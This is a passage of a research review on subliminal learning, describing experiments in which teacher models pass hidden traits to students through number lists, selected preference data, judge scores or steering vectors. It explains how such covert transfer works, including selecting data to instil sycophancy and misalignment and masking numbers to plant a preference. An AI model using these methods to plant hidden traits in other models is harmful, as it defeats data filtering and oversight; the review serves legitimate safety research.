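Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to study in detail. The task is to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. The network has one output for each digit from 0 to 9 and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning.

The teacher trains on images of digits, using only its ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did, but trains only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs. Its digit outputs get no training, yet afterwards it can recognise digits far better than chance.

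Li and colleagues ran this experiment on a network with one hidden layer and varied which parts could change.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Shared starting weights, all weights trainable | 75.16% |
| Shared starting weights, output weights frozen | 73.11% |
| Shared starting weights, only the auxiliary output weights trainable | 8.37% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |

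Guessing gives about 10%, so nothing transferred between models with different starting weights. The frozen versions show that the transfer happens in the hidden layer, which the digit outputs and the auxiliary outputs share. When the student changes this layer to match the auxiliary outputs, its digit outputs change too.

Li and colleagues describe the link with a kernel, a matrix that measures how much a training step on one input and output changes another output on another input. Let M be the kernel from the auxiliary outputs on a noise image to the digit outputs on a real image, and let g be the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit outputs. If teacher and student each take one step, the student's digit outputs change by approximately

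−ηε M Mᵀ g

Mᵀ describes how the teacher's training on digits changed its auxiliary outputs, and M describes how the student's training on those outputs changes its digit outputs. When the models share starting weights, the two matrices are transposes of each other, so the inner product of the change in the student's digit outputs with −g is ηε|Mᵀg|². This is the squared length from the earlier argument, expressed in terms of outputs. The student's digit outputs therefore move, to a first approximation, in a direction that lowers the teacher's loss. When the starting weights differ, two unrelated matrices replace M and Mᵀ, and the inner product is no longer a squared length.

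The kernel account also predicts that the number of auxiliary outputs limits how many independent directions M can pass on. Accuracy rose sharply as Li and colleagues increased this number from one towards ten, then levelled off at about 83%. The account further predicts that varied inputs reveal more of the teacher's change than similar ones, as in the two-weight example. Consistent with this, random noise worked better than real images of digits.

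Over many steps the student's weights drift away from the starting point, and the two matrices no longer match exactly. Li and colleagues split the student's change into one part that keeps the helpful square and other parts that come from drift and from the teacher's training on other images. They treat these other parts as noise that averages out, which is plausible, but they assume it rather than prove it.

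Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, directly tested what happens over many steps. They trained 100 students from different seeds, each paired with a teacher that shared its starting weights. At each step they compared the gradient for matching the auxiliary outputs with the gradient for recognising digits. They calculated the digit gradient only for this comparison, not to train the student.

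The two gradients agreed slightly in direction on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a similarity of about 0.002, positive or negative, so the agreement was small but larger than random directions would give. Over roughly 300 steps, it added up to an average accuracy of 55.28%, although individual students ranged from 26% to 76%.

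Kitkana and Arora tested whether this small agreement caused the learning by removing it. They subtracted the part of the student's step that pointed along the digit gradient whenever the two gradients agreed. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, which is chance level, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. A gentler method, which penalised changes from the student's starting outputs early in training, reduced the agreement without removing it, and the student still reached 48.97% accuracy.

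A trait can fail to pass between models that share starting weights if the teacher moves too far from those weights in training. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) trained teachers at different learning rates; a higher rate moves the teacher's weights further from where they started.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
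|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

At a rate of 0.01, the teacher was still accurate but the student learned nothing about digits. The auxiliary outputs contained an estimated 1.79 bits of information about the digit, compared with 1.84 in a case where transfer worked, but a student at the old starting point could no longer use that information. This is what we would expect from the one-step argument, since it relies on Δ being small. The exact threshold applies only to this network and training method.

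### Pythia and OLMo models from different seeds

The digit experiment suggests that different starting weights prevent transfer, but its student is trained only on noise. Language models from different seeds learn from huge amounts of similar text before the experiment begins. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used such models to test which properties a teacher and student must share for a trait to transfer.

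The researchers ran most of their experiments on Pythia models with 160 million weights. These are base models, which continue text and do not follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on 10,000 filtered sequences from each teacher. They then measured the probability each student gave the animal in new sentences of the same kind, and subtracted the probability from a control student trained with the same settings.

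The comparison needed models that differ only in their starting weights. The PolyPythias project had released three such models, but Tang and colleagues discovered that they were not what their description promised. Their weights differed from the original model's at step 0, but at step 1 they were identical, apparently because something in the software had reset them. The researchers therefore trained new models with different starting weights and the original data order. (The problem does not affect the PolyPythias runs that vary the starting weights and data order together.)

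Each pair of base models had about ten teachers and at least 30 combinations of student settings. Transfer between different models was weak and appeared with only some settings, so an average could have hidden it. Tang and colleagues therefore found the highest probability that any control student of a pair assigned to the animal, and counted the runs that exceeded it. To estimate how many would exceed it by chance, they repeatedly reassigned the control label at random among runs with the same settings. When both starting weights and data order differed, 5,010 of 26,879 runs exceeded the highest control, while 95% of the random reassignments produced 586 or fewer such runs.

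The table gives the share of runs that beat every control and the median gain among those runs, in percentage points of probability.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
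| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initialization, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initialization, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Different initialization and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Across sizes and families** | | |
| Pythia with 160 million and 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, including between models of different sizes, which cannot share starting weights, so shared initialization is not necessary. But the medians cover only the successful runs. These are nearly all runs for the same model, but only the best fifth for Pythia models that differ in both respects. A typical run in that condition gained less than 0.8 points, and the real gap between the conditions is wider than the gap between the medians.

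The comparison between conditions therefore has to use all runs. When the trait was a preference for dogs, students of the same Pythia model gained between 38 and 46 points more on average than students in the other three conditions. Students that shared only the initialization gained about 7 points more than those that shared neither initialization nor data order. Sharing only the data order had no significant benefit.

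The medians of 1.9 with the same data order and 0.8 without it are not evidence that a shared data order helps when the initialization differs, because the two groups contain different mixtures of animals. Dogs transferred most strongly, and they account for about half of the successful runs in the first group but only a fifth in the second. For dogs alone, the median gain was 3.3 points with the same data order and 5.6 without it.

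The OLMo models have about 1 billion weights, and the experiment tested only a preference for elephants. The preference again passed far more strongly between copies of the same model than in the other three conditions, which did not differ significantly from one another. Sharing only an initialization therefore gave no detectable advantage. The OLMo pairs with the same initialization were trained on different collections of text, whereas the Pythia pairs saw the same text in a different order. Training on different text may change two models enough to remove the benefit of a shared initialization, but the model families differ in other ways too.

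A retrained copy of Pythia-160M tests more directly what counts as "the same model". Tang and colleagues trained it with the original initialization, data order and software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32, which changes the rounding errors. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same initialization but different data orders. Most of the advantage of using the same model therefore comes from sharing its trained weights, which is also the condition in the one-step argument. Models that start from the same random initialization but are trained separately keep only a small part of that advantage.

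### Senders and receivers

Tang and colleagues also looked at when the effect appears during training. They took checkpoints of Pythia models from step 25,000 to step 143,000 and used each one as both teacher and student. Transfer was weak at the early checkpoints and then rose sharply, at a step that differed between models. Teachers fine-tuned from the early checkpoints already had a nearly perfect preference for the animal, so a weak preference does not readily explain the weak transfer.

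Using one checkpoint as the teacher and another as the student separated the two roles. Some checkpoints were good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one. Numbers from the checkpoint at step 85,000 gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than they gave that checkpoint itself. A simple formula fitted the results well:

transfer ≈ teacher's strength × student's strength

With a correction for how close the two checkpoints were in training, it accounted for 95 to 98% of the variation in the Pythia experiments, so shared weights are not the only factor. The one-step argument guarantees that |JΔ|² is not negative, but it gives no reason to expect a large value, and the value can change as the model learns.

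This may also explain why transfer between two different models can be much stronger in one direction than in the other, because the product of teacher strength and student strength changes when the models swap roles.

A separate set of experiments trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. Each student wrote ordinary text that did not mention animals, and the teacher supplied its probabilities at every position. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Pairs in which the teacher and student were the same model had no consistent advantage.

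This is weaker evidence of a hidden signal than it seems, because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position. The student can learn from a slightly raised probability even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed the names of ten animals from the training signal, transfer from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one almost disappeared, but some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model. They ran this test using only the teacher's most likely tokens, and other words related to bears may still have contributed.

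### Null results between larger models

Larger models have mostly failed to pass traits to a different model, as in Cloud and colleagues' test with GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. Blank and colleagues suggest that this is because models represent the same trait differently. In Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, they found an internal direction for each of ten traits and tested whether adding it helped the model predict numbers written under the influence of that trait. The directions reliably helped each model predict its own numbers, but OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's. This fits the earlier formula, in which transfer fails if r(student) and r(teacher) do not point the same way. However, the test measured prediction, not whether a student acquired the trait.

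Dubiński and colleagues also found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron, a model from another developer. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, the control student 9.3% and the original model 9.8%. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so the model could learn the task.

With more data, a small effect can appear between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats. Each student in the Pythia experiments saw a hundredth as many. After training, the Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training, and the Qwen student named them in 57 to 80%. Each setting had only one seed, but runs with 200,000 sequences and two seeds showed the same gap.

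Differences in method help reconcile these results. Tang and colleagues could measure small changes in probability, and they searched many combinations of settings for any that worked. A study that trains a few students and counts the animals in their answers could easily miss a gain of one or two points. Tang and colleagues' strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, although the control students deteriorated similarly without acquiring the preference. The training did little such damage to the OLMo models.

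Pythia models trained from different seeds also have more in common than Qwen and Nemotron do. The Pythia models share an architecture, a tokenizer and nearly all their training text, while the developers of Qwen and Nemotron chose these separately. But Tang and colleagues also found transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures and training texts, and similar but not identical tokenizers. It remains open whether an equally wide search would find a small effect between larger models such as Qwen and Nemotron.

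## What in the training numbers carries the trait

When a student model picks up a preference for owls from a teacher's number lists, those lists must differ from the ones an ordinary model would write. Researchers have proposed that the difference lies in particular numbers linked to owls, in a few positions where the choice of number depends on the trait, or in a slight bias across the whole dataset. Each proposal has experimental support in some setting. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things: some experiments measure how the teacher's trait changes the data, while others measure how the student responds to each number.

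### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. They suggest that subliminal learning works as follows:

1. A teacher that has been told to love owls gives "owl" a higher probability even while it writes numbers.
2. This also raises the probability of numbers entangled with "owl", such as "087", so they appear more often in the training data.
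3. The student learns to write "087" more often, which raises its own probability of "owl".

The output layer could create such links. A model has tens of thousands of tokens, but its final vector has only a few thousand entries, so the tokens' output embeddings cannot all be at right angles to each other. As with glitch tokens, moving the final vector along the output embedding of "087", w(087), also changes the logit of "owl" in proportion to w(owl) · w(087).

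With w(087) = (1, 0) and w(owl) = (0.3, 0.95), the logit of "owl" rises by 0.3 for every 1 that the logit of "087" rises. If most other tokens' logits rise by less than that, "owl" becomes more probable. The product w(owl) · w(087) is the same in either order, so raising the logit of "owl" also raises the logit of "087".

To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number with the highest probability at the point where the model would name the animal. Then, without any training, they told the model that it loved the number 23, and its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning on numbers had worked for 7 of the 18 in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and both failed for bulls, dogs and lions.

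The datasets from the original study also fit the hypothesis. For most animals, the entangled numbers were more common in that animal's dataset than in the others, often clearly enough to identify the animal. Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues restricted a GPT-4.1 nano teacher to tokens with a probability above 5%. This reduced the transfer of a preference for owls from 60% to about 28%. Improbable tokens therefore carry part of the trait, but the filter removes all of them, whether or not they are entangled with "owl".

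### How well output embeddings explain the link

Velmurugan (September 2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested whether similarity between the output embeddings of a number and an animal explains why prompting a model with the number changes which animal it names as its favourite. The test used 18 animals and 1,110 numbers in two Llama 3.1 models. The average correlation between embedding similarity and the number's effect on the animal was 0.188 in the 8-billion-weight model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-weight model. Even the higher correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the effect.

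Velmurugan also copied the internal vector at the answer position from one number prompt into another. On a scale where 1 means the final answer fully follows the copied vector, copying halfway through the layers scored 0.038 in the smaller model and 0.773 in the larger one. In the larger model, most of what determines the animal is therefore already in that vector halfway through the network.

For two Qwen3 models, which split numbers into single digits, Velmurugan scored all the digits of three-digit numbers and found no positive link between the two directions of prompting. Averaging the scores per digit and combining numbers of different lengths produced a positive correlation, but it disappeared after controlling for length. These experiments concern prompting with fixed weights, and Velmurugan notes that they do not identify how a trait transfers in training.

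A student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, gives another reason to doubt that the link depends only on particular tokens. In one example, telling a model to love an entangled number raised its probability of naming the animal from 1% to 93%. When they wrote the same number in Roman, Chinese and Thai numerals, the probability was still 75%, 71% and 34%, respectively. The model seems to respond partly to the number itself, however it is written.

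There is also direct evidence that entanglement can carry a trait in training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a student and then replaced the output embedding of the preferred token with substitutes of known similarity to that token's neighbours. More of the preference transferred with more similar substitutes, except when the substitute was so similar to the neighbours that it could no longer compete with them. In a version that used number sequences written by a teacher, entanglement contributed to the transfer but was not the main cause. The trait there was a favourite digit, and 36 of the 40 tokens with the most similar output embeddings were other numbers. A link between numbers and owls may well be weaker.

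### Frequency and order

Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers, either within each reply or across all replies, to test whether the trait depends only on how often each number appears. Transfer fell drastically, and they concluded that most of the effect came from sequences rather than specific numbers. A commenter on *It's Owl in the Numbers* raised this result as an objection to the entanglement hypothesis. Schrodi and colleagues later found a similar drop in Qwen and Gemma models.

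Tang and colleagues got a different result with small base models. They counted how often each number came first in the 10,000 replies from a teacher with a preference. They then took replies from the model without the preference, kept their prompts and lengths, and replaced every number with an independent random draw based on those counts. This preserves less of the teacher's data than shuffling does, because it uses only the first number in each reply.

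| Models | Preferences tested | Share of transfer that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Three Pythia models with 160 million weights | Four traits | 40–92% |
| Four OLMo models with about 1 billion weights | Elephants | 5–36% |

The share of the transfer that the artificial lists kept also changed during pretraining. For a preference for dogs in Pythia-160M, it was 62% at the end of training but roughly 100% at steps 115,000 and 125,000. When Tang and colleagues combined teachers and students from different checkpoints, the share depended mainly on the teacher. A teacher's number frequencies can therefore carry almost all of a preference at one stage of training and only part of the same preference at another.

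Cloud and colleagues used larger chat models and gave the teachers a system prompt, while the Pythia and OLMo teachers were fine-tuned base models. Any of these differences could explain the contrasting results. But OLMo and Pythia also differed from each other under the same method, so the balance between frequency and order depends at least partly on the model.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the trait depends on divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers after the same text. Suppose a list begins "285, 574". A teacher that loves cats and one that loves owls might both continue with 384, so the student would learn nothing about the animal from that number. If the cat teacher would then write 912 and the owl teacher 118, the next position is a divergence token.

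To test the idea, Schrodi and colleagues masked the divergence tokens. Masking leaves a number out of the training loss, so the student still receives it as input but does not learn to predict it. This removed most of the transfer, even though the student still trained on the rest of the numbers.

Divergence tokens can explain why shuffling the numbers disrupts transfer so much. If 912 is a sign of the cat teacher only when it follows "285, 574, 384", moving it elsewhere removes the clue without changing how often 912 appears. This explanation doesn't require a general link between 912 and cats. Velmurugan cites the work on divergence tokens as an argument that training can transfer a trait without such links.

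Divergence tokens show where a cat teacher's numbers differ from an owl teacher's, but not why the cat teacher is more likely to produce 912.

### Log-linearity

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account that also covers ordinary text. Let s be a system prompt, p a user's prompt and r a response. They assume that

log Pr[r | s, p] ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

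where φ turns the system prompt into a vector, ψ turns the prompt and response into another vector, and the angle brackets mean the inner product. Vectors with around 10,000 entries approximate the probabilities of real models fairly well, and longer vectors do better.

The effect of a system prompt is the difference it makes compared with no system prompt, written ∅:

log Pr[r | s, p] − log Pr[r | p] ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s) − φ(∅)⟩

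If s is "You really love owls", a training example has a positive value when that prompt makes it more likely. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, assume that fine-tuning mainly changes φ(∅), the model's default state, by moving it in the direction of the sum of the examples' ψ vectors. Under this assumption, if the examples' values have a positive sum, the student will behave somewhat as if it had received the owl prompt.

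A teacher's own replies lean toward owls on average. The left side of the last equation, averaged over replies the teacher writes with the owl prompt, is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. A single list may not show this lean. Suppose the values for individual lists follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 48% of the lists would then point away from owls. But the total over 10,000 independent lists would average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so it would almost certainly be positive.

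The same reasoning suggests that a researcher could produce a trait by selecting existing data instead of generating it. Preference datasets pair a better response r⁺ with a worse one r⁻, and training makes the better one more likely. Aden-Ali and colleagues score each pair by how much the system prompt strengthens the preference:

score = (log Pr[r⁺ | s, p] − log Pr[r⁻ | s, p]) − (log Pr[r⁺ | p] − log Pr[r⁻ | p])

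They keep the pairs with the highest scores and train a student on them without the system prompt. When the prompt was an instruction to answer in Spanish, the student learned to do so, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. The method also worked for preferences for animals and for the persona of an evil ruler.

This method works across model families, unlike most number experiments with larger models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used it to select data for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for misalignment. In every student model tested, the selected data strengthened the trait more than randomly selected data did. Syla and Li assume that ψ is roughly the same in different models, which would explain this result. The assumption is more plausible for ordinary text than for lists of numbers, where transfer between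 model families has usually failed or been weak.

Log-linearity does not show whether the signal is sparse or diffuse, because a sum can come from a few large contributions or many small ones. It also does not explain why a particular response has a positive score. To find that out, a researcher has to run the model with and without the system prompt. The formula is short partly because ψ and φ contain all the detail.

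### Random numbers without a teacher

Long and Paulo (November 2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, removed the teacher altogether. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a chat model with about 1 billion weights, 19,990 prompts that asked it to continue a list of numbers. The replies it trained on were uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a student on all the random numbers.
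2. Estimate how much each number in the replies pushes this student towards naming elephants as its favourite animal.
3. Mask some of the numbers, chosen by this estimate.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the same data with the mask.

The estimate, called influence, is an inner product of two gradients:

influence = g(number) · g(elephant)

Here g(number) is the gradient of the loss for predicting that number, and g(elephant) is the gradient of the loss for answering "elephant" to 50 questions about favourite animals, minus the average gradient for 16 other animals. A training step on the number moves the weights by −η g(number), which lowers the loss for "elephant", relative to the other animals, by about η times the influence. Training on a number therefore favours "elephant" if the influence is positive and disfavours it if the influence is negative.

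Before training, the model named elephants in 17% of its answers. Masking the 27% of numbers that worked most strongly against elephants raised this to 80%. Masking the same share at random had almost no effect, and masking the numbers that most favoured elephants reduced the figure to nearly zero. The results are averages over five seeds.

| Share of numbers masked, starting with those most against elephants | Answers naming elephants |
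|---|---|
| 1% | 22% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 27% | 80% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 83% |

The 27% mask also affected other animals, though not equally. Cats rose from 2% to 54%, lions from 13% to 47% and wolves from 4% to 45%. Snakes, dragons and orangutans reached only 6–8%, and polar bears hardly changed.

Long and Paulo tested whether a few numbers were responsible by dividing the ranking into ten equal groups and masking one group at a time. The share of elephant answers rose steadily, from 1% when they masked the group most favourable to elephants to 50% when they masked the least favourable. It passed 18%, the level for random masking, around the fifth and sixth groups. Numbers at the ends of the ranking matter most, but those nearer the middle also have an effect.

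Uniformly random numbers contain no preference for elephants. When the model trains on all of them, the pushes for and against elephants roughly cancel, and its answers stay near their original level. The mask removes the pushes in one direction. Long and Paulo used the model's own gradients to calculate what to leave out, so the information about elephants comes from that choice. Aden-Ali and colleagues' selection method works similarly, but chooses whole responses instead of single numbers.

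The useful numbers differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same training recipe. They also depended on when Long and Paulo measured influence. With the original model instead of the student from step 1, masking the numbers that worked against elephants raised the rate only to about 25–28%, although masking the favourable ones still lowered it sharply. The method worked best in models that write a multi-digit number as one token.

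Long and Paulo call this a preliminary research note. They expect the results to hold up, but they have not explored every possibility and are unsure why the method works.

### Transfer among similar traits

A teacher's numbers do not always strengthen its own trait most. Zhao and Zhong (October 2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained a student on numbers from a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald, and the student's preference for green rose more than its preference for emerald. They measured such effects as

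SL(z, z′) = average of log (probability of z′ after training / probability of z′ before)

where z is the teacher's trait and z′ is any possible answer. The average is over ten questions.

The study covered 30 combinations of model, type of trait, type of data and training method, with 30 traits in each. In 678 of the 900 cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's. The teacher's trait came first in the remaining cases, about 25%, compared with the 3% expected if the order were random. Related traits, such as colours of similar hue or cities in the same region, gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 combinations.

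The pattern does not depend on numbers. When Zhao and Zhong replaced numbers with randomly chosen tokens, the transfer between groups of traits was similar, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.96. Training on the data seems to move the student towards a region of related preferences, whose structure comes from the model rather than the symbols in the data.

Zhao and Zhong also compared several possible predictors of transfer in 12 settings with Qwen2.5-7B. One was how similarly two traits changed the teacher's probabilities for the first number. Its correlation with transfer ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. Two measures based on entanglement did much worse, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44. A bias across many numbers therefore predicted transfer better than links between particular numbers and the trait, even without information about the order of the numbers.

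### Transfer through a judge's scores

A student can also acquire a trait without training on anything the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Kim and Choi had a student write lists of numbers or invented syllables. A judge, which was a language model with a favourite animal, scored each list by the log probability it assigned to that list. The student was trained with a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes eight attempts at a prompt and training favours the higher-scoring ones.

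Because this training changes the student in many ways unrelated to animals, Kim and Choi compared pairs of students that differed only in which animal their judge preferred. They ran 48 versions of the experiment with small Llama and Qwen models and excluded two because too few of the students' lists followed the required format. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student shifted detectably towards its judge's preferred animal, and six of these 17 used only numbers. The shifts were small. For example, a shift of 0.035 on their scale means the relative probability of the two animal names differs by about 7% between the paired students. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the scores that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared.

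In this setting, the signal in the numbers can be described briefly. Each judge was biased towards larger or smaller numbers, and a single ranking of 12 animals correctly predicted the direction of the difference for all 66 pairs. The ranking was unrelated to the animals' real sizes. Judges that scored syllables favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name.

The bias depended more on mentioning the animal in the judge's prompt than on telling the judge it loved the animal. Changing "You love" to "You hate" mostly preserved the preference for larger or smaller numbers. In six experiments with reworded prompts, the trait transferred five times when the prompt said the judge loved the animal, three times when it said the judge hated the animal, and twice when it mentioned the animal neutrally.

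For one small training step, Kim and Choi show that

shift towards the animal ∝ covariance(d, k)

For each list, d is the difference between the two judges' scores, and k measures how much more likely the list becomes when the student's weights change to increase its preference for the animal. The scores can differ greatly without causing transfer if the lists on which they differ do not affect that preference.

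Kim and Choi also tested judges that had the same preference but a different origin. They fine-tuned some on comparisons that named both animals in the same words, with only the preference reversed. These judges expressed the preference reliably in new comparisons, but it showed up only a quarter to two fifths as strongly in their scores for the student's lists. In three experiments with syllables, these judges changed the student but did not reproduce the transfer. Judges from the other model family also had clear preferences, but they favoured different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer.

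### Sparse in the data, diffuse in the student

One formula can show how the signal can be both sparse and diffuse. Compare a student that trains on a teacher's numbers with one that trains on numbers from the same model without the trait. If both see the same preceding text, the expected difference after one small step is

η Σ (p_teacher − p_neutral) × influence

where the sum runs over every position and every number that could come next. The bracket is the difference that the trait makes to a number's probability, and the influence is Long and Paulo's measure of how that number affects the student's preference.

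The result on divergence tokens is mainly about how much the trait changes the teacher's choice at each position. At most positions it hardly changes the choice, so a small share of positions contributes most of the signal. Long and Paulo's result is about how the numbers affect the student. Nearly any number can push the student slightly towards or away from elephants, so a mask can create a preference from numbers that no teacher wrote. The teacher's signal can therefore be concentrated in a few positions even though nearly any number can influence the student.

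The formula also accounts for the effects of frequency and order. If the bracketed term for a number is similar wherever that number appears, matching the teacher's frequencies will preserve much of the transfer, as in the Pythia models. If the term changes with the preceding text, shuffling the numbers will destroy most of the transfer, as in GPT-4.1 nano. The bias towards larger or smaller numbers described by Kim and Choi is a simple case in which many numbers shift together.

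The difference in settings explains much of the disagreement about whether the signal is sparse or diffuse, but not why Pythia relies more on frequency than OLMo does. None of these studies applied all the tests to the same teacher's numbers. A study that masked divergence tokens, matched frequencies and ranked numbers by influence, all on one dataset and with students from several seeds, would show how much the accounts overlap.

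Neither factor yields a general list of "elephant numbers". The influence of a number changes with the model, the seed and the stage of training, and the bracketed term depends on how the teacher acquired its preference. A researcher can calculate both factors for a particular pair of models, but would have to recalculate them for each new pair.

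## What changes inside the student model

In language models fine-tuned with LoRA on a teacher's numbers, much of the student's new trait depends on a single direction in the residual stream, even though fine-tuning slightly changes millions of weights. Blank and colleagues found this direction by comparing the student's internal activity with that of the original model. Researchers have since disagreed about which training methods allow the trait to transfer, and no one has a short explanation of why the direction makes some numbers more likely than others.

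### The teacher's vector and the student's vector

Blank and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. They gave the teachers system prompts that set a preference, an emotion or a persona, and trained each student on 10,000 filtered number sequences. After training only on numbers, one student answered general questions in short, haiku-like verses, and another talked like a pirate.

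They then computed two vectors:

v(teacher) = average of [h_original(trait prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)]

v(student) = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_original(neutral prompt, x)]

Here x is a request for numbers, and h is the residual stream at the marker that opens the model's reply. The teacher's vector measures the effect of the trait prompt on an unchanged model, while the student's vector measures the effect of training on a model that never saw that prompt.

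Averaging removes effects that vary between requests. If the trait prompt moves the residual stream from (1, 4) to (3, 5) on one request and from (2, 0) to (4, −1) on another, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0).

During the first 1,000 training steps, the student's shift became steadily more similar in direction to the teacher's vector, while a control student stayed at a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Because all the vectors come from requests for numbers, they could resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the trait. Blank and colleagues therefore subtracted the part that the traits had in common. Afterwards, each student's vector was still similar to its own teacher's, but its similarity to other teachers' vectors was typically close to zero.

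### Removing and adding the vectors

Two vectors can point the same way without causing the behaviour, so Blank and colleagues intervened on both.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Undo the student's change along its own vector | Over half of the trait disappears |
| Add the student's vector to the original model, without training | The model expresses the trait much more often |
| Remove the teacher's vector while the teacher writes numbers, keeping the trait prompt | Students trained on the numbers acquire almost none of the trait |
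| Add the teacher's vector to the original model while it writes numbers, without the trait prompt | Students trained on the numbers acquire the trait |

To undo the student's change, they did not simply set the component along the vector to zero, which could have put the network in an unnatural state. They replaced it with the original model's component. If u is the student's vector scaled to length 1, the new residual stream is

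h_student − (h_student · u) u + (h_original · u) u

For example, with u = (1, 0), h_student = (5, 2) and h_original = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). The first entry returns to its value before training, and the second keeps its value after training.

The results were similar for computer code, paraphrased text, several LoRA settings and a teacher fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to prefer cats. That teacher's student named cats in only 19.2% of answers, but adding the student's vector to the original model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

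In Qwen, adding the vector did not fully reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, and removing it left part of the trait in place. Blank and colleagues chose the layer, token positions and strength separately for different tests, so these results are roughly the best that one vector can achieve. Because the vector is a mean difference, it cannot capture changes that vary with the prompt, and these may account for part of the remaining effect.

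### Why numbers can teach a vector with a meaning

According to Blank and colleagues, a steering vector has effects that come from its meaning, such as making "owl" a more likely answer, and meaningless side effects on unrelated outputs, including numbers. Filtering the data removes every sign of the meaning but leaves the side effects. A student can reproduce those side effects by learning the vector, and it then learns the meaning too.

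A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a model's internal vector has two entries, a and b, and three of its logits are

owl = a

384 = a + b

912 = a − b

The teacher's vector is (0.2, 0), which raises all three logits by 0.2. The student is trained to match only the increases for 384 and 912, so its vector (a, b) must satisfy a + b = 0.2 and a − b = 0.2. The only solution is the teacher's vector, so the student's logit for "owl" also rises by 0.2.

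The links in a real model are more complex and pass through many layers. A model with different links, like the earlier student from another seed, may need a different internal change to match the same numbers, so the side effects are useful mainly to a student with the same links as the teacher.

Blank and colleagues checked that the teacher's vector does affect numbers in this way. They added it to the original Qwen model at a single token position, without the trait prompt, and measured how well the model predicted a cat-loving teacher's numbers. The average loss per token fell from 0.727 to 0.682. The full trait prompt lowered the loss by 0.141, so the vector accounted for about 32% of the prompt's effect.

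The strongest support for the idea comes from an experiment with random vectors, which have no known meaning. Blank and colleagues added them to a teacher model while it wrote numbers, and students trained on those numbers learned the vectors too. Students also learned vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang, but these had changed the teacher's style in fewer than 20% of cases, and the students' style hardly changed either. A student can therefore learn a vector without acquiring the trait, which appears only if the vector can produce it.

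### Predicting which traits transfer

If this is right, adding a trait's vector to the original model should predict whether the trait will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen. The rate at which the vector made the model name an animal correlated with the rate at which a trained student named it (ρ = 0.752). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never produced the animal, and no preference transferred. Peacocks were an exception at first. Their vector worked well, but the student had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data, though it had after ten.

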